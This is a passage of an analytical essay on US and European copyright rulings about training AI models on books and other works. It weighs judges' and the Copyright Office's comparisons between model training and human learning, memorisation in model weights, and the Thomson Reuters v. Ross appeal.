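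The authors themselves argued that using their books to train Claude was like using them to teach a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to forbid it. Alsup drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because authors have no right to stop people learning from their books. Readers may have to pay to get a book, but he thought it "unthinkable" to charge them again each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

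The authors also complained that the models had memorised the creative parts of their work. Alsup replied that a person could memorise all the modern classics and imitate a blend of their best writing without breaking the law.

The plaintiffs also feared competition from books written with Claude's help. Alsup likened this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. According to Fortune (2025), he thought copyright was meant to encourage new works, not to protect authors from competition.

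The comparison decided only part of the case. Alsup imagined a reader who had obtained her books lawfully, and he did not count the comparison in Anthropic's favor when he considered its library of pirated books. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Since Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, the settlement is poor evidence that developers must pay to train on books they have bought.

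### Chhabria's objection

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided Kadrey v. Meta, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". He wrote that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" creating a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

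Chhabria gave the example of a model trained on biographies. It might not hurt sales of Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon Johnson, but it could hurt sales of lesser-known books about Johnson, and fewer people would then write biographies. Legal Newsline quotes Chhabria as saying that no other use has "anything near the potential to flood the market" in this way.

This argument does not depend on how models learn. Even a model that learned to write by exactly the same process as a child could flood the market.

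Meta still won, because the authors had offered no evidence that Llama's output would reduce demand for their books. Chhabria stressed that the ruling affected only those thirteen authors, and he expected training on protected works without permission to be illegal in most cases. He added that a developer who lost would often have to pay for a licence rather than stop.

Chhabria did discuss how models learn in another part of the order, where the difference from people helped Meta. Some law professors who supported the authors had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta was using the books for their original purpose and the use was not transformative. Chhabria disagreed. He said a model predicts a missing word, updates itself according to whether it was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times, which is not how a person reads.

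That is a fair summary of next-word training. People may also learn partly by prediction, but no reader goes through nearly as many rounds of correction.

Chhabria also considered a professor who copies a book for a student, who then uses what she learns to do great things. The professor helps one person, whereas anyone can use Llama, so Meta's copying could lead to far more new writing. He therefore counted this scale in Meta's favour when he considered the purpose of the copying, though it might count against Meta when a judge considers the effect on the market.

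Both sides in these disputes have said that training resembles human learning. The plaintiffs in Bartz and the professors in Kadrey said so to argue for restricting training, while developers have said so to defend it.

### The Copyright Office's student

Meta told the US Copyright Office that the process behind generative AI "is similar to human learning". Others made the same comparison, and some relied on a 2021 article by the law professors Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. Lemley and Casey argued that people, like machines, often copy an author's words when they only want to learn the ideas, and that the law often allows this.

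The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025, rejects the argument that training is inherently transformative because it is like human learning. The Office's simplest reason is that people have no general right to copy works to learn from them. A student cannot copy every book in a library to educate herself and has to buy the books or borrow lawful copies. The Office saw no reason to give a computer more freedom.

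The Office also argued that machines learn differently from people in ways that matter to copyright. People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, whereas training involves perfect copies that a computer can analyse almost instantly. The resulting model can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

The point about the student is stronger because it would hold even if a network learned exactly as she does. The contrast between perfect copies and imperfect impressions is less convincing because it compares what a developer uses for training with what a person retains from reading. A trained model, like a person, may retain only an imperfect impression of most of its examples.

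Although the Office rejected the comparison, it thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, though less so if the model's purpose was to produce the same kind of work for the same audience. The document has limited authority because it was a "pre-publication" version and does not bind judges. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), it came out the day before the Trump administration reportedly fired the head of the Office. As of July 2025, there was still no final version (HHR Art Law, 2025).

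### Whether the weights contain copies

Digital photographs, like a model's weights, are stored as numbers that people cannot read directly. The Copyright Office points out that the common JPEG format stores a picture as numbers describing a series of waves, from which a computer can rebuild the image. In the Office's view, if a model produces a near-exact copy of a work from its training data that the user's prompt did not supply, the work must exist in the weights in some form. For example, researchers prompted an image generator with the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got a portrait almost identical to one in its training data.

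Models cannot store all of their training data. Public Knowledge, a campaign group, told the US Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion took up 4 gigabytes, while its training pictures took up about 80,000, so the weights are far too small to hold a usable copy of each picture. The Office concluded that weights can infringe copyright only if a model has retained a substantial amount of someone's protected expression, which has to be shown for the particular model and work.

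The two Californian judges made very different assumptions about memorisation. Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word and could have reproduced them. He still found the training transformative, because the public used the models only through other software, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any user had received an infringing copy. He said that the case would be different if a user had received one.

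In Kadrey, Meta's expert tried to make the Llama models reproduce the authors' books and never got more than 50 words and punctuation marks. The authors' expert got the model most prone to reciting to reproduce 50 words and punctuation marks in 60% of tests. Meta had trained its models not to recite, so their weights may have retained more of the books than the tests produced.

In November 2025, two European courts ruled on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In Getty Images v. Stability AI, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later, in GEMA v. OpenAI, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them largely intact. The courts applied different laws to different models. Their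 findings of fact are compatible, since a model can memorise a famous song without keeping a copy of an obscure photograph.

A person who knows a poem by heart must also have it stored somehow in her brain, and Alsup thought nobody should charge her for remembering it. But she can't give her memory to someone else, whereas a developer can copy a file of weights any number of times, and every copy can produce the same text. A person also needs permission for some uses of what she has memorised. For example, an actor who has learned a modern play needs a licence to perform it for a paying audience.

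A judge needs to know whether an author's words are in a model's weights, but the comparison with human skill depends on whether the model can write well without them. A model that recites a page of a novel has memorised that page, which is no evidence that it can write. The recitation also doesn't show that everything else the model writes is copied, since the networks that Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained could learn a rule as well as memorise.

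### The law after September 2026

On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided a case about a legal search engine. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judge's opinion. A start-up called ROSS built a competing service that answered legal questions with passages from opinions.

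ROSS trained its program on about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copyright protected the headnotes and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used its material for a very similar purpose.

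Her opinion describes such a program as "effectively learning to recognize patterns", but ROSS still lost, in what she called an ordinary copyright case.

The ruling does not overturn Alsup's and Chhabria's decisions, because appeals from California go to a different court. The facts also differ. ROSS's program only returned passages that judges had already written, and Alsup had declined to rely on an earlier decision in the same dispute for that reason. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the copyright owners' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

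The reasoning seems most likely to apply to a company that trains a model on a publisher's work to replace that publisher. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that also translates emails and corrects code. Chhabria had already suggested that training a model to produce substitutes for the originals could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one. When the Third Circuit ruled, no American appeals court had yet decided whether training a generative model is fair use. Alsup and Chhabria agreed that such training is highly transformative but disagreed about how far market harm could outweigh that.

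### Learning alike and being allowed alike

Whether a network learns as a person does is a separate question from whether its developer may legally do what a reader may do. American judges have allowed Google to scan entire books to build a searchable index, so copying can be fair use even when the machine learns nothing. ROSS's program did learn, at least in the sense the court had in mind, but that did not help ROSS's fair use defense.

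Chhabria's objection depends on how much a machine can write, however it learns. The objection would apply in full to a machine that learned to write from the same books as a particular novelist, by the same process as in her brain, if its owner could run ten thousand copies that each produced a novel a day. A machine that learned in a completely different way from humans and wrote one book a year would hardly affect anyone's sales, though its developer would still need to get the books lawfully.

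Another reason to let people learn freely is that learning is good for them, and this reason doesn't depend on how they learn. Those who regard a network as a tool will say this reason cannot apply to it. They could accept that training closely resembles practice and still deny that a network has any claim to be taught.

Alsup used the comparison to answer an argument the authors had made, and his answer needed only the premise that copyright does not forbid learning, so his ruling is not evidence that Claude learned from the books as a reader would. Chhabria's remark about how people read is also not evidence that Llama learned differently from a person, because he was deciding whether Meta had put the books to a new purpose. Meta could have done that even if Llama had read them exactly as a person does.
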